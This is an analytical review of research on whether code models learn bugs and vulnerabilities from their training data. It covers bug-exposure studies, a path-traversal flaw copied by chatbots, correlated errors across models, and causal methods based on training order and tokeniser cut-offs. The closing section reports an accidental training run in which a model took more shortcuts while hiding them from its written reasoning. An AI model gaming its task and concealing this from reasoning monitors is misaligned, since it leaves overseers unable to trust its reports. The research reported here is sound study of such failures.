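Jesse and colleagues had already found that a bug's lifetime is related to what models write. Bugs that Codex reproduced had taken developers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 where Codex wrote the fix and 121 where it wrote neither. Natural-looking bugs could both last longer and be easier for a model to produce. Alternatively, long-lived bugs may be more common in Codex's training data, in which case lifetime affects the output only through exposure and is not a confounder. We can't determine which explanation is right from these data because nobody has measured how natural the bugs look.

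The medians also show that the means in the table are a poor summary. The median for all the pairs can't be higher than 265, but the mean is 6,169, so a minority of extremely long-lived bugs in very busy projects must account for most of the total. A few large projects could explain much of the difference between the groups.

### Popular code

Popularity is another likely confounder. People copy popular code more often, so an old version of it is more likely to survive somewhere. When Lozhkov and colleagues found several near-identical files, they kept the one from the project with more stars and forks, which made popular projects more likely to stay in the corpus. Programmers also imitate the conventions of popular projects, so a model may predict those projects' code easily even if the exact file was not in its corpus.

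A buggy copy usually differs from its repaired original by a single statement, so the software that removed near-duplicates would normally keep only one of the two, probably the original, which is likely to have more stars. The copy would remain mainly if the original had also changed a good deal in other ways. The pairs with only the bug in the corpus may therefore come largely from files that developers later rewrote, which could make them unusual in another way.

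The effect of popularity depends on which outcome a researcher measures. If a whole passage is familiar to a model, the bug and the fix both become more probable, so much of the effect cancels out when their scores are compared. The effect remains in counts of what the models wrote, because a model is more likely to match either version exactly in familiar code. The rate of matching neither version was highest when neither was in the corpus, as one would expect if familiarity with the surrounding code matters.

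The exposure test may pick out common code. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes the predecessor of StarCoder2, warns that a similar check does not filter out generic snippets. Marone and Van Durme found that only 1.6% of 50-character strings in a large sample of text occurred elsewhere in it, so most matches in text are informative, but 50 characters of Java can easily be a standard loop or function call. If many programmers have independently written the same faulty line, it will probably be in the corpus, and a model can easily generate it without having been trained on that particular file.

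### Bugs that nobody fixed

Karampatsis and Sutton could include a bug only if someone had noticed it, fixed it by changing one statement and described the fix in a recognizable way. A bug that is still in its project has no fix to compare it with. Such bugs may also affect models most, since the original code and all its copies contain the bug and no corrected version exists. We can learn little about them from Al-Kaswan and colleagues' results.

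The data also lack mistakes that programmers corrected before committing the code, many of which were probably easy to see. The programmers who wrote the remaining bugs missed them, and often reviewers and automatic tests did too, so these bugs are likely to look more natural than most bugs. This may partly explain why models write them so readily, even when neither the buggy nor the fixed version was in the corpus.

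To fill this gap, researchers could draw a random sample of files from the corpus and have experts look for bugs in them. This would be slow, but it would include bugs that no developer had found, which more mining of commit histories would miss.

### A vulnerability that most chatbots wrote

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed a single vulnerability from online tutorials to chatbots. It occurs in a short program that makes the files in one folder available on the web. The program takes the folder's name and adds the address a visitor requests, but does not check the address for "..", which means the folder above. An attacker can use ".." to read files outside the public folder. Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,756 projects on GitHub that they could attack this way.

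The oldest copy they found was a snippet posted in 2010. Commenters pointed out the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the program and declared it safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think the tests didn't reveal the flaw because web browsers normally remove the ".." before they send a request. Meanwhile, the code spread to programming courses and to Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views.

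Akhoundali and colleagues then had several popular chatbots write such a program without third-party libraries, ten times each, and attacked the results. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. After they asked the chatbots to make the programs secure, 42 were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure program from the start, 56 were vulnerable.

They conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from public code. This is plausible, and the history they traced makes it very likely that the training data contained many copies. But they had no chatbot that had never seen the pattern, so they can't tell how many of the 76 vulnerable answers a chatbot would have written without having seen it. Adding the requested address to the folder name is the obvious way to write the program, and some of the programmers behind the 1,756 projects may have arrived at it independently. The ban on third-party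 libraries probably also ruled out some of the easiest safe solutions. The 95% rate is alarming for anyone who uses the code, but it is weaker evidence about exposure than Al-Kaswan and colleagues' much less dramatic comparison.

*Broken by Default* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. Several models consistently left out a safety check when writing C code that reserves memory. The study takes this consistency as a sign that training data influenced the models, because most public C code lacks the check. But the models might also consistently leave it out because it is easy to overlook.

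Researchers could have made an imperfect comparison by requesting the same file server in several programming languages, including some whose tutorials handle the address safely. If the chatbots had written safe programs in those languages, there would be stronger evidence that unsafe tutorials caused the bug, although the languages' built-in functions might also explain the difference.

### A fairer comparison

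Al-Kaswan and colleagues' data would support a better analysis than comparing whole groups. For each of the 1,109 pairs with only the bug in the corpus, a researcher could look for similar pairs among the 11,286 with neither version. The matched pairs should have the same type of bug, statements of similar length and a similar number of commits before the fix. They should also come from equally popular projects, or from the same project where possible. If the models still wrote the bug more often when it was in the corpus, differences in these characteristics would no longer be likely explanations. The same method would work for pairs with only the fix in the corpus.

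The researcher should also treat the project, not the pair, as the independent unit. The 16,899 pairs come from at most 1,000 projects, so many of them share authors, habits and a history of copying.

It is harder to match pairs on how natural the bug looks. StarCoder2's probabilities are unsuitable because training on the bug changes them, so they are partly a mediator. Ratings from programmers who do not know which version is correct, or scores from a model trained on neither version, would avoid this problem.

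Researchers could also measure exposure better with Jahanshahi and Mockus's method, which finds whole files by their fingerprints. They could list every version of a file that contains a given bug and check which ones are in The Stack v2. This would avoid confusing the bug with similar code elsewhere. They could also count the different versions that contain the bug and test whether models write a bug more often when more versions contain it.

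World of Code also records when files were copied. Whether someone copies a file a week before a fix or a week after it is largely chance, especially if the fix was not urgent or widely announced. Researchers could therefore compare bugs that entered the corpus because people copied the file just before the fix with bugs whose files people copied just after it. Both groups would probably be about equally popular, long-lived and natural-looking, but only the first group would have been in the model's training data.

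## Comparing models trained on the same public code

Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared statements in a model's corpus with statements outside it. Researchers could also compare whole models, as Ray and colleagues compared whole projects. If training on bad code makes a model write bad code, models with worse corpora should write worse programs. Testing this requires models whose corpora differ, but most developers train on much the same public code.

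### Nine models writing C

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) collected about 331,000 C programs written by nine models from 2023 and 2024. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". The prompts asked for at least 50 lines and did not mention security. The researchers removed near-copies and ran the remaining 310,531 programs through ESBMC, which uses logic to search for an input that makes a program fail. ESBMC found a vulnerability in 62% of the programs, verified 8% as free of the faults it can detect, and ran out of time on most of the rest.

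| Model | Company | Vulnerable | Out of time | Vulnerable, among programs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Google | 67% | 16% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 65% | 26% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Google | 64% | 24% | 87% |
| Falcon2-11B | TII | 63% | 25% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 62% | 26% | 88% |
| Falcon-180B | TII | 62% | 29% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 57% | 37% | 93% |
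| Code Llama 13B | Meta | 53% | 30% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 51% | 32% | 81% |

The 16-point gap between Gemma and Llama 2 is far too large to be chance, although Tihanyi and colleagues call the differences between the models minor. The ranking is unreliable, however, because GPT-4o-mini goes from third best to worst if we count only programs with a verdict. By either count, more than half of each model's programs were vulnerable. The problem persists in newer models. *Broken by Default* reports vulnerabilities in 55.8% of 3,500 programs that seven models wrote for security-critical tasks.

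The models also made similar kinds of error. Two were among the three most common for every model: using a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) when it might hold no address, and reading input unsafely with scanf, a standard C function. But scanf accounted for 43% of the errors in GPT-4o-mini's programs and only 9% in Llama 2's. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 programs that failed to compile or run, from seven models and in four languages, and found that the types of error varied strongly between models. Whether models "differ little" therefore depends partly on how finely researchers sort the errors.

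### A shared corpus or a hard task?

One explanation for the common errors is that all nine models learned from public C code, which is full of unchecked pointers and unsafe input. Another is that C makes these mistakes easy, because programmers must manage memory themselves and a program usually seems to work without the checks. Tihanyi and colleagues mention both causes when they discuss pointers.

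The data cannot separate them because there was no model without the exposure. Suppose that a model trained without the unsafe code would write vulnerable programs 10% of the time. Exposure would then have added 52 percentage points. If that model would also write them 62% of the time, exposure would have added nothing. A regression has the same problem. The slope of vulnerability on exposure is

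slope = Cov(exposure, vulnerability) / Var(exposure)

If every model has the same exposure, the effect of exposure can't be estimated, because the calculation is zero divided by zero. Ray and colleagues' data had many faults, but their projects used 17 languages, so there was variation to study. The nine models' exposure probably differed somewhat, but outsiders can't measure the differences without the corpora.

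ESBMC may also make the models look more alike than they are. Errors with scanf were 28% of the total. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program that reads two whole numbers with scanf and adds them, and ESBMC reported a buffer overflow for each number. These are not overflows in the usual sense, where input is too long for the memory reserved for it, because scanf stores a whole number in a fixed amount of memory. If ESBMC flags most uses of scanf, any model that writes interactive C programs will seem to make this mistake.

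In *Broken by Default*, models asked to review their own vulnerable code identified the problem 78.7% of the time. They could often tell safe code from unsafe, which suggests that they had picked up a habit of leaving out the checks. But human programmers also catch their own mistakes in review, so this is weak evidence for the corpus explanation.

### Programmers who had never seen GitHub

Programmers working independently can make the same mistakes, and so can AI agents. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities independently write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting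 programs, 48 passed the entry tests and were run on a million random inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

The most common mistake was in geometry, where many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Joint failures in the 1986 experiment also came mostly from geometric calculations, and its students could not have learned their mistakes from GitHub, which didn't exist yet. The difficulty of the problem is therefore a plausible cause of the agents' errors too. The corpus could also be a cause, because the task is decades old and the agents' training data may include other people's solutions.

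The 429 inputs also represent fewer than 429 separate coincidences. In each of the three programming languages, at least two programs failed on 419 inputs. All of these are among the 429, so any two languages share at least 409 inputs. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the same few mistakes repeated across languages.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains how difficulty alone can produce correlated errors. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 90%. Two language models with no training data in common each fail half the time overall. On any given task, one model's failure has no effect on the other's. The chance that both fail on a random task is

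0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

Without the difference in difficulty, the probability that both models make an error would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.41. The correlation between their errors is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that two models learned their errors from the same files.

### Copies and correlated errors

Even if exposure varied, nine similar models would be weaker evidence than nine independent ones. Researchers who study repositories have long had the same problem with copied code. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) mapped 428 million files from 4.5 million non-fork GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct files. They made the map to help other researchers choose samples. A random sample of files would contain many copies, much as Ray and colleagues' data contained variants of bitcoin.

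Copies also distorted early tests of machine learning on code. Researchers usually train a model on some files and test it on others, but a file in the test set may be a copy of one in the training set. The model can then score well on that file by memorizing its copy. Allamanis's *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) examined ten collections of code and found that performance for users could be up to 50% worse than reported.

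Removing duplicate programs does not make the models that wrote them independent. Tihanyi and colleagues removed 20,469 near-copies, but only 283 were matches between different models. The models wrote different programs with the same kinds of error.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this dependence matters. If n measurements have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

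(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.6) = 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6 independent models. As the number of models grows, this count approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand such models would count as fewer than 1.7.

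Tihanyi and colleagues did not report the correlation between their models' errors, but the models were not independent. The nine models came from five companies, and Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. In the table, the share of vulnerable programs differs by an average of 3.4 percentage points between models from the same company and 6.7 points between models from different companies. This is only weak evidence that shared origins make models more similar in this respect, because there are only four same-company pairs and companies reuse training methods as well as data.

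Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The figure for human judges was 5.79. Kohli also tested whether the models voted together only because some questions were harder. When the questions were sorted into ten levels of difficulty, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

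That result suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every language model. Shared data may not explain all of the remaining gap either, because similar designs or training methods could also contribute to it.

The best-known result in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) comes from 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This is an agreement rate, so it can't be used as r in the formula. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between each model's ratings and a person's had a correlation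 of about 0.65 between models, even those from different companies. That would make the 20 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. But an unusual rating by the person shifts all the differences in the same direction, so the true correlation between the models' errors is probably lower.

More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. Shared data could explain this, but so could mistakes in the answer key, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same right answer. Company names also may not show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

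Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used 15 models' internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.26, nine models provide about as much independent evidence as three models with uncorrelated errors.

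The best evidence about code comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five such programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected from independent failures. Combining programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of that gain. The researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce the influence of difficulty, but difficulty still varies within each group.

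A low effective sample size makes an estimate imprecise. The lack of unexposed models is a separate problem that would remain even if all the models were independent.

### Matching averages

Researchers sometimes look for the influence of training data by comparing human code with model code. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, studied code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as missing comments or unexplained numbers. They gave four models 1,000 Java tasks from textbooks and Stack Overflow and compared the results with human solutions. The frequencies of smells in human and model code had correlations of 0.996 to 0.999 for nine types of smell in how code is written, and 0.73 to 0.88 for four types in how code is organised.

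The correlation of 0.99 does not show that the models learned the smells from people, because the human code consisted of reference solutions to the same tasks, not training files. A high correlation is also unsurprising because some smells have far more opportunities to occur than others. For example, a program has many more lines that could be badly indented than switch statements that could lack a default case. Any two large collections of Java would probably show a similar pattern. To judge whether 0.99 is remarkable, we would need the correlation between code from two groups of human programmers.

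Matching frequencies also do not imply matching cases. Suppose that among the human solutions to 100 tasks, 40 contain unexplained numbers and 10 contain empty error handlers, and that a model's solutions have the same totals. The model's 40 programs with unexplained numbers could still all be for tasks where the human solution had none. Even if the same tasks were affected, those tasks might lead anyone to take the same shortcut. Nobody can attribute a model's empty error handler to a particular training file without knowing what the model would have written if it had not been trained on that file.

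Correlations also don't show differences in level. The models' code had 63% more smells than the human code on average. One type of smell, mostly classes that were defined but never used, occurred about once per program for every model and never in the human solutions. Models can therefore share a fault that is absent from the human code used for comparison.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* provides better evidence because it found exact copies of specific historical bugs in model output, but it also tested no models trained without the public code.

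### Models with different corpora

To provide the missing contrast, researchers need models with documented corpora, some where the code pattern of interest is common and others where it is rare. The models should otherwise have the same size, design and training. Choosing models from different companies would not provide this contrast because, as Ghanem points out, companies typically train on much of the same data.

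Paul and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Siddiq and others that came close to such a comparison. Siddiq's team trained ten small models on three known datasets and found that the most frequent code smells in the training data were also the most frequent in the models' code. They did not analyse the correlation or test for a causal link. It would be more informative to test whether a smell twice as common in one dataset as in another was also more common in the code of models trained on the first dataset. If every model wrote the smell equally often, the training data would probably not be the cause.

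Different corpora usually differ in more than one pattern. A corpus with few unchecked pointers may also have less beginner code, which could make the model better in general. Researchers can partly correct for this with a second pattern that is equally common in both corpora. Suppose that model A, whose corpus has more unchecked pointers, leaves out the check in 18% of programs, and model B in 10%. For the second pattern, the figures are 15% and 12%. Difference-in-differences gives

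(18 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 5 percentage points

Comparing two patterns of mistakes assumes that any general difference in quality affects both equally, which is more believable when the mistakes are similar and in the same language. Researchers can avoid some of the problems with such comparisons by deliberately altering a corpus and training models on the original and altered versions. With existing corpora, the number of distinct corpora limits the sample size, however many models and programs researchers test.

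## Training order and vocabulary cut-offs as natural experiments inside a model

A single training run also allows comparisons between texts the model has trained on and texts it has not yet reached. Developers usually shuffle the texts and feed them to the model in small batches, adjusting its parameters after each one, so halfway through, the model has trained on a random half of them. A file's popularity and how natural its bugs look do not affect which half it is in.

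In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used training order to measure memorization, which they define as how training on a text affects the model's ability to predict it. A year later, they used an arbitrary limit on a model's vocabulary in a similar way. Neither paper is about failures, but both estimate a causal effect inside a single model. Al-Kaswan and colleagues' comparison of bugs inside and outside a corpus could not reliably do this.

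### From a shuffle to an estimate

The treatment is training on a text. The outcome is the text's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. It is always negative, and values closer to zero mean the model predicts the text better. Each text has a treatment step g, at which the model trains on it. Researchers can measure the outcome at any checkpoint c, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Held-out texts are never used for training, so their treatment step is infinite.

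The simplest estimate is the average log-probability of the trained texts minus that of the held-out texts at the same checkpoint. This works if chance alone decided which texts the developers held out. But developers may prepare the two sets differently, for instance by removing duplicates only from the training set. Lesci and colleagues therefore preferred difference-in-differences:

effect = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g − 1)] − [Y(∞, c) − Y(∞, g − 1)]

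Y(g, c) is the average log-probability, at checkpoint c, of the texts with treatment step g. The first bracket is how much that average has risen since just before the model trained on those texts. The second is how much the average for the held-out texts rose over the same period, which estimates how much the average for the trained texts would have risen if the model had not trained on them.

In an invented example, the trained texts' score rises by 40, from −4,100 to −4,060, and the held-out texts' score rises by 20, from −4,150 to −4,130. The effect is 40 − 20 = 20. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 70, because the trained texts were already 50 points easier to predict at the earlier one. Comparing texts with their own earlier scores also reduces noise, since some texts are much more predictable than others.

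The estimate assumes that trends are parallel and that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions were open to doubt in the Cursor study, but here a random shuffle determined when the model trained on each text.

### Which texts leave a trace

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are small and dated by current standards, but their developers published the training data in order, along with many checkpoints. Each training step used 1,024 texts of about 2,000 tokens each, and the first pass over the corpus took about 95,000 steps.

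The published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated all the texts between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 from each group. This gave them 14,300 training texts, including some from a second, partial pass that they analysed separately. They added 2,000 held-out texts and measured the log-probability of all 16,300 at 96 checkpoints. The grouping probably understates the immediate effect of training on a text, because that effect had about 500 steps on average to fade before the next checkpoint.

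The immediate effect was stronger early in training and roughly followed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. It then faded over about 25,000 steps and levelled off. The lasting effect was greater in larger models and too small to measure in the smallest. At the end of the first pass, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups, and it was largest for the most recent ones. The pattern in the model with 410 million parameters predicted the pattern in the largest model well, so developers could study memorization with less compute before training a large model.

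Lesci and colleagues suggest that large parameter changes early in training overwrite what the model learned before, while the small changes near the end leave more of it intact. This is plausible, but the shuffle does not test it, because it randomizes only a text's position. The model sees a late text at a low learning rate and also trains little afterwards. Separating these two effects would take further runs with a different learning-rate schedule.

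If the recency effect also holds for code, whether a bug was in the corpus is a crude measure of exposure. A buggy file used in the first week of training may matter much less than one used in the last. Al-Kaswan and colleagues could not account for this because they knew only whether a statement was in the corpus.

The finding contradicts *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models and reported that training order had little influence on memorization. *Pythia* counted a text as memorized only if the model could continue its opening word for word, and found such texts spread evenly through the training data. Lesci and colleagues think the different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement. Their measure can detect changes in log-probability that are too small to make a model recite a passage, which the earlier measure would miss. Counting exact copies also assumes that the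 model would not have produced the text without training on it. Lesci and colleagues consider this reasonable for long, complex passages but not for short ones, which is a problem for studies that count exact copies of one-line bugs.

Stella Biderman, *Pythia*'s lead author, now accepts that training order matters. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that data from later in training has more influence on a model's behaviour.

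### Detecting a model's ancestry

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the shuffle, but to test whether someone secretly built a model from another developer's model. The researchers correlated the log-probability that the suspect model gives each training text with the text's position in the original training order. Because a shuffle decided those positions, the correlation should be zero apart from chance if the suspect model has nothing to do with the original run, whatever the texts contain. They could therefore calculate exactly how likely chance alone was to produce a correlation at least as strong as the one they observed.

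They tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the original models, so order accounted for at most 1% of the variation between texts. The researchers could detect them only because they could test up to a million short sequences. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass was still detectable after a further 2.3 trillion tokens of training. Some groups in which Lesci and colleagues found no lasting effect may therefore have had one too small to detect in 100 texts.

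The test also exposed an apparent error in the records for pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its developers documented it as trained on the version of the corpus without duplicates, but its log-probabilities match the order of the version with duplicates. The probability of such a match by chance is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. If Kuditipudi and colleagues are right, anyone who used the documented order to study that model assigned its texts to the wrong treatment steps. Better statistics would not fix this error, just as they would not fix the mislabelled TypeScript files in Ray and colleagues' data.

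### Subwords on either side of a limit

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, provides the kind of arbitrary cut-off that regression discontinuity requires. Its vocabulary contains single characters, whole words and fragments of words (subwords). The word "hello" is a single token if it is in the vocabulary, but otherwise the tokeniser might split it into "he" and "llo".

Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts with single characters. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text and joins them into a new subword. Each subword is ranked by when it was added. The algorithm stops at a size the developer chose beforehand, such as 32,000. The subword at rank 31,990 therefore gets its own token and the one at rank 32,010 does not, although the two are about equally common.

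Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used this limit to find out whether a model gives a string of letters a higher probability when the string has its own token. Comparing all the subwords inside the vocabulary with all those outside would be misleading, because the ones inside are more common. So they ran the algorithm past the limit to see which subwords would have come next, and looked at a window of 5,000 subwords around the cut-off. They had to train their own models, because the developers of open models like Pythia and OLMo typically do not publish the subwords that missed the cut. They then fitted

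Y = f(rank) + ψ × W

Y is the average log-probability of the subword's letters in the places where they occur. W is 1 if the subword is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. f(rank) is a straight line that captures any gradual change with rank, and ψ is the jump at the cut-off. The method assumes that, without the cut-off, the log-probability would change smoothly with rank, so a jump there must come from being in the vocabulary.

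A wider window gives more data, but its subwords are less similar and the estimates rely more on the straight line being right. The estimates were unstable with windows of fewer than 500 subwords and became stable once the window included at least 1,000 on each side.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside. The difference is 2.88 nats (natural-log units), so having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, which made a string about 2.7 times as probable.

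A perfect model would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser splits it, because the letters are the same. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, so a string that needs two tokens is 32,000 times less probable than a string that needs one, a gap of 10.4 nats. In the 57-million-parameter model, the gap shrank rapidly during the first 2,000 steps of training but then slowly grew again. The gap differed little between models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, so we can't assume that it disappears in much larger ones.

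These results apply only near the cut-off. A very common word such as "return" has no similar word outside the vocabulary, so there is nothing to compare it with. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the effect may extend further, because the log-probability hardly changed with rank inside their window. But the effect was weaker when they limited the vocabulary to 8,000, perhaps because strings near that limit are more common and the model is trained on them more often, even when the tokeniser splits them. The estimate at 32,000 may therefore be too high for common subwords.

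### Cut-offs and faulty code

The vocabulary limit could cause a failure by itself. Suppose a safe and an unsafe C function do the same job and programmers use them equally often, but only the unsafe one's name has its own token. With an effect of 1 nat, a model that would otherwise choose evenly between them would write the unsafe name 73% of the time, and counting unsafe code in the corpus would not explain why. Such cases are probably rare, because the algorithm tends to give equally common names similar ranks, so the limit can separate them only if both are near it.

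Filters on a training corpus create cut-offs that are more useful for studying failures. For example, the developers of daVinci-LLM crawled code only from repositories with at least ten stars. Repositories with nine stars are probably much like those with ten, but only those with ten could enter that part of the corpus. Researchers could collect bugs and their fixes from both groups and test whether the model favours the bug over the fix more often when the repository had ten stars. Popularity, which may have distorted Al-Kaswan and colleagues' comparison, would be almost the same in both groups.

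To compare repositories just above and below a ten-star cut-off, researchers would need each repository's star count on the day of the crawl. The comparison would fail if maintainers often asked friends for a tenth star, since the repositories just above the cut-off would have more ambitious owners than those just below it. If the corpus contained copies of the nine-star code elsewhere, the model's exposure to the two groups would differ less than it seems to. The result would apply only to obscure projects, just as the tokeniser results apply only to subwords near the vocabulary cut-off.

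### What the subtraction removes

Suppose that a developer trains a model on a set of buggy files. This raises the log-probability of those files by 0.5, and that of similar buggy files outside the corpus by 0.4. The 0.4 is generalization, because the model has learned a habit that it also applies to code it never trained on. If the similar files serve as the untrained group, difference-in-differences gives

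0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

The 0.1 is the right figure for someone concerned with copyright or privacy, who wants to know how much a model retains of one particular file. Someone investigating failures needs the 0.4, which the method has removed, because people mostly use models to write new programs. An investigator who took the 0.1 as the full effect of the buggy files on the model would understate the effect on those files by four-fifths and miss the effect on new code completely.

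Lesci and colleagues did not make this mistake, since they claim to measure only memorization. Their counterfactual is the same model trained without the text in question but with all the other data, including any other buggy files. Whatever a model learns about the text from the rest of the data therefore cancels out, including how to do the task. *TRAP* (2026), a privacy study, describes the same effect in a method that compares models trained with and without a text.

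The researcher also cannot recover the 0.4 from the held-out files alone, because in a real training run, learning from millions of other texts makes those files more probable too. To find out how much of the improvement came from the buggy files, the researcher would need a second run without them.

The subtraction can even mislead researchers about memorization when the corpus contains near-copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, showed this with 1,500 short question-and-answer texts. 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 sets of five near-copies, which the researchers made by changing one token in an answer. They fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 separate times, each time on a random half of the texts. For each text, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not.

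| | Unique texts | Texts with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in prediction error from training on the text itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the models' answers to the real answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |

Training on a text with near-copies had only about a third of the usual effect, yet the models reproduced its answer about five times as accurately. On average, a model that had not trained on the text had still trained on two of its four near-copies and learned much of the answer from them. Similarly, removing one of fifty copies of a faulty function might make almost no difference to a model that reliably writes that function.

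These figures describe the average result of many training runs, whereas Lesci and colleagues' estimates describe a single run. Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the two. A developer deciding what to put in the next corpus needs the average, because nobody can predict how a particular run will turn out. An investigator who wants to know why a released model fails needs estimates for the run that produced it, because another run on the same data in a different order might not fail in the same way.

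A study can keep generalization in its result by measuring it as a separate outcome. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates, without retraining, how a model would perform if a particular batch came at a different point in training. It measures memorization on the batch itself and generalization on data from outside the corpus. For a study of failures, the outside data could be programming tasks with tests that reveal the bug.

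### Using the order to study bugs

The natural order of training is unlikely to reveal how a model learns a common habit, because shuffling makes every stretch of training nearly the same. In the Pythia models, each stretch of 1,000 steps covered 1,024,000 texts. If 1% of all texts contained an unsafe pattern, a typical stretch would include about 10,240 of them, and chance would usually change that number by only about 100, or 1%. A researcher would be looking for the effect of a 1% difference in exposure while the model was changing for many other reasons. The nine models that wrote C programs posed a similar problem.

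A shuffle is more useful for testing whether training on a particular bug makes a model more likely to repeat it. Researchers could take pairs of buggy and fixed statements, like those that Karampatsis and Sutton collected, and look up when the model trained on each bug. At every checkpoint, they would subtract the log-probability of the fix from that of the bug, to cancel out any general familiarity with the surrounding code. They could then compare how much this difference changed for bugs the model had just trained on with how much it changed for bugs the model had not reached yet.

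This comparison would control for the most worrying confounder in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' data, which is that some bugs look more natural than others. How natural a bug looks could affect whether it got into the corpus, but if the files were shuffled, it could not affect when the model was trained on them.

Copied bugs would still bias the comparison. A bug in a single file has an even chance of appearing in the first half of training. If ten copies are scattered through the corpus, the chance that at least one appears in the first half is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The bugs the model had already trained on would therefore include nearly all the widely copied ones, making popularity a confounder again. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only bugs with the same number of copies. Even then, they would learn only what a bug's own file adds to what the model has learned from similar bugs elsewhere.

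### A penalty applied by mistake

Measuring an effect that spreads through a whole model requires a second training run for comparison, and sometimes an accident provides one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without properly doing the task. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

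*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

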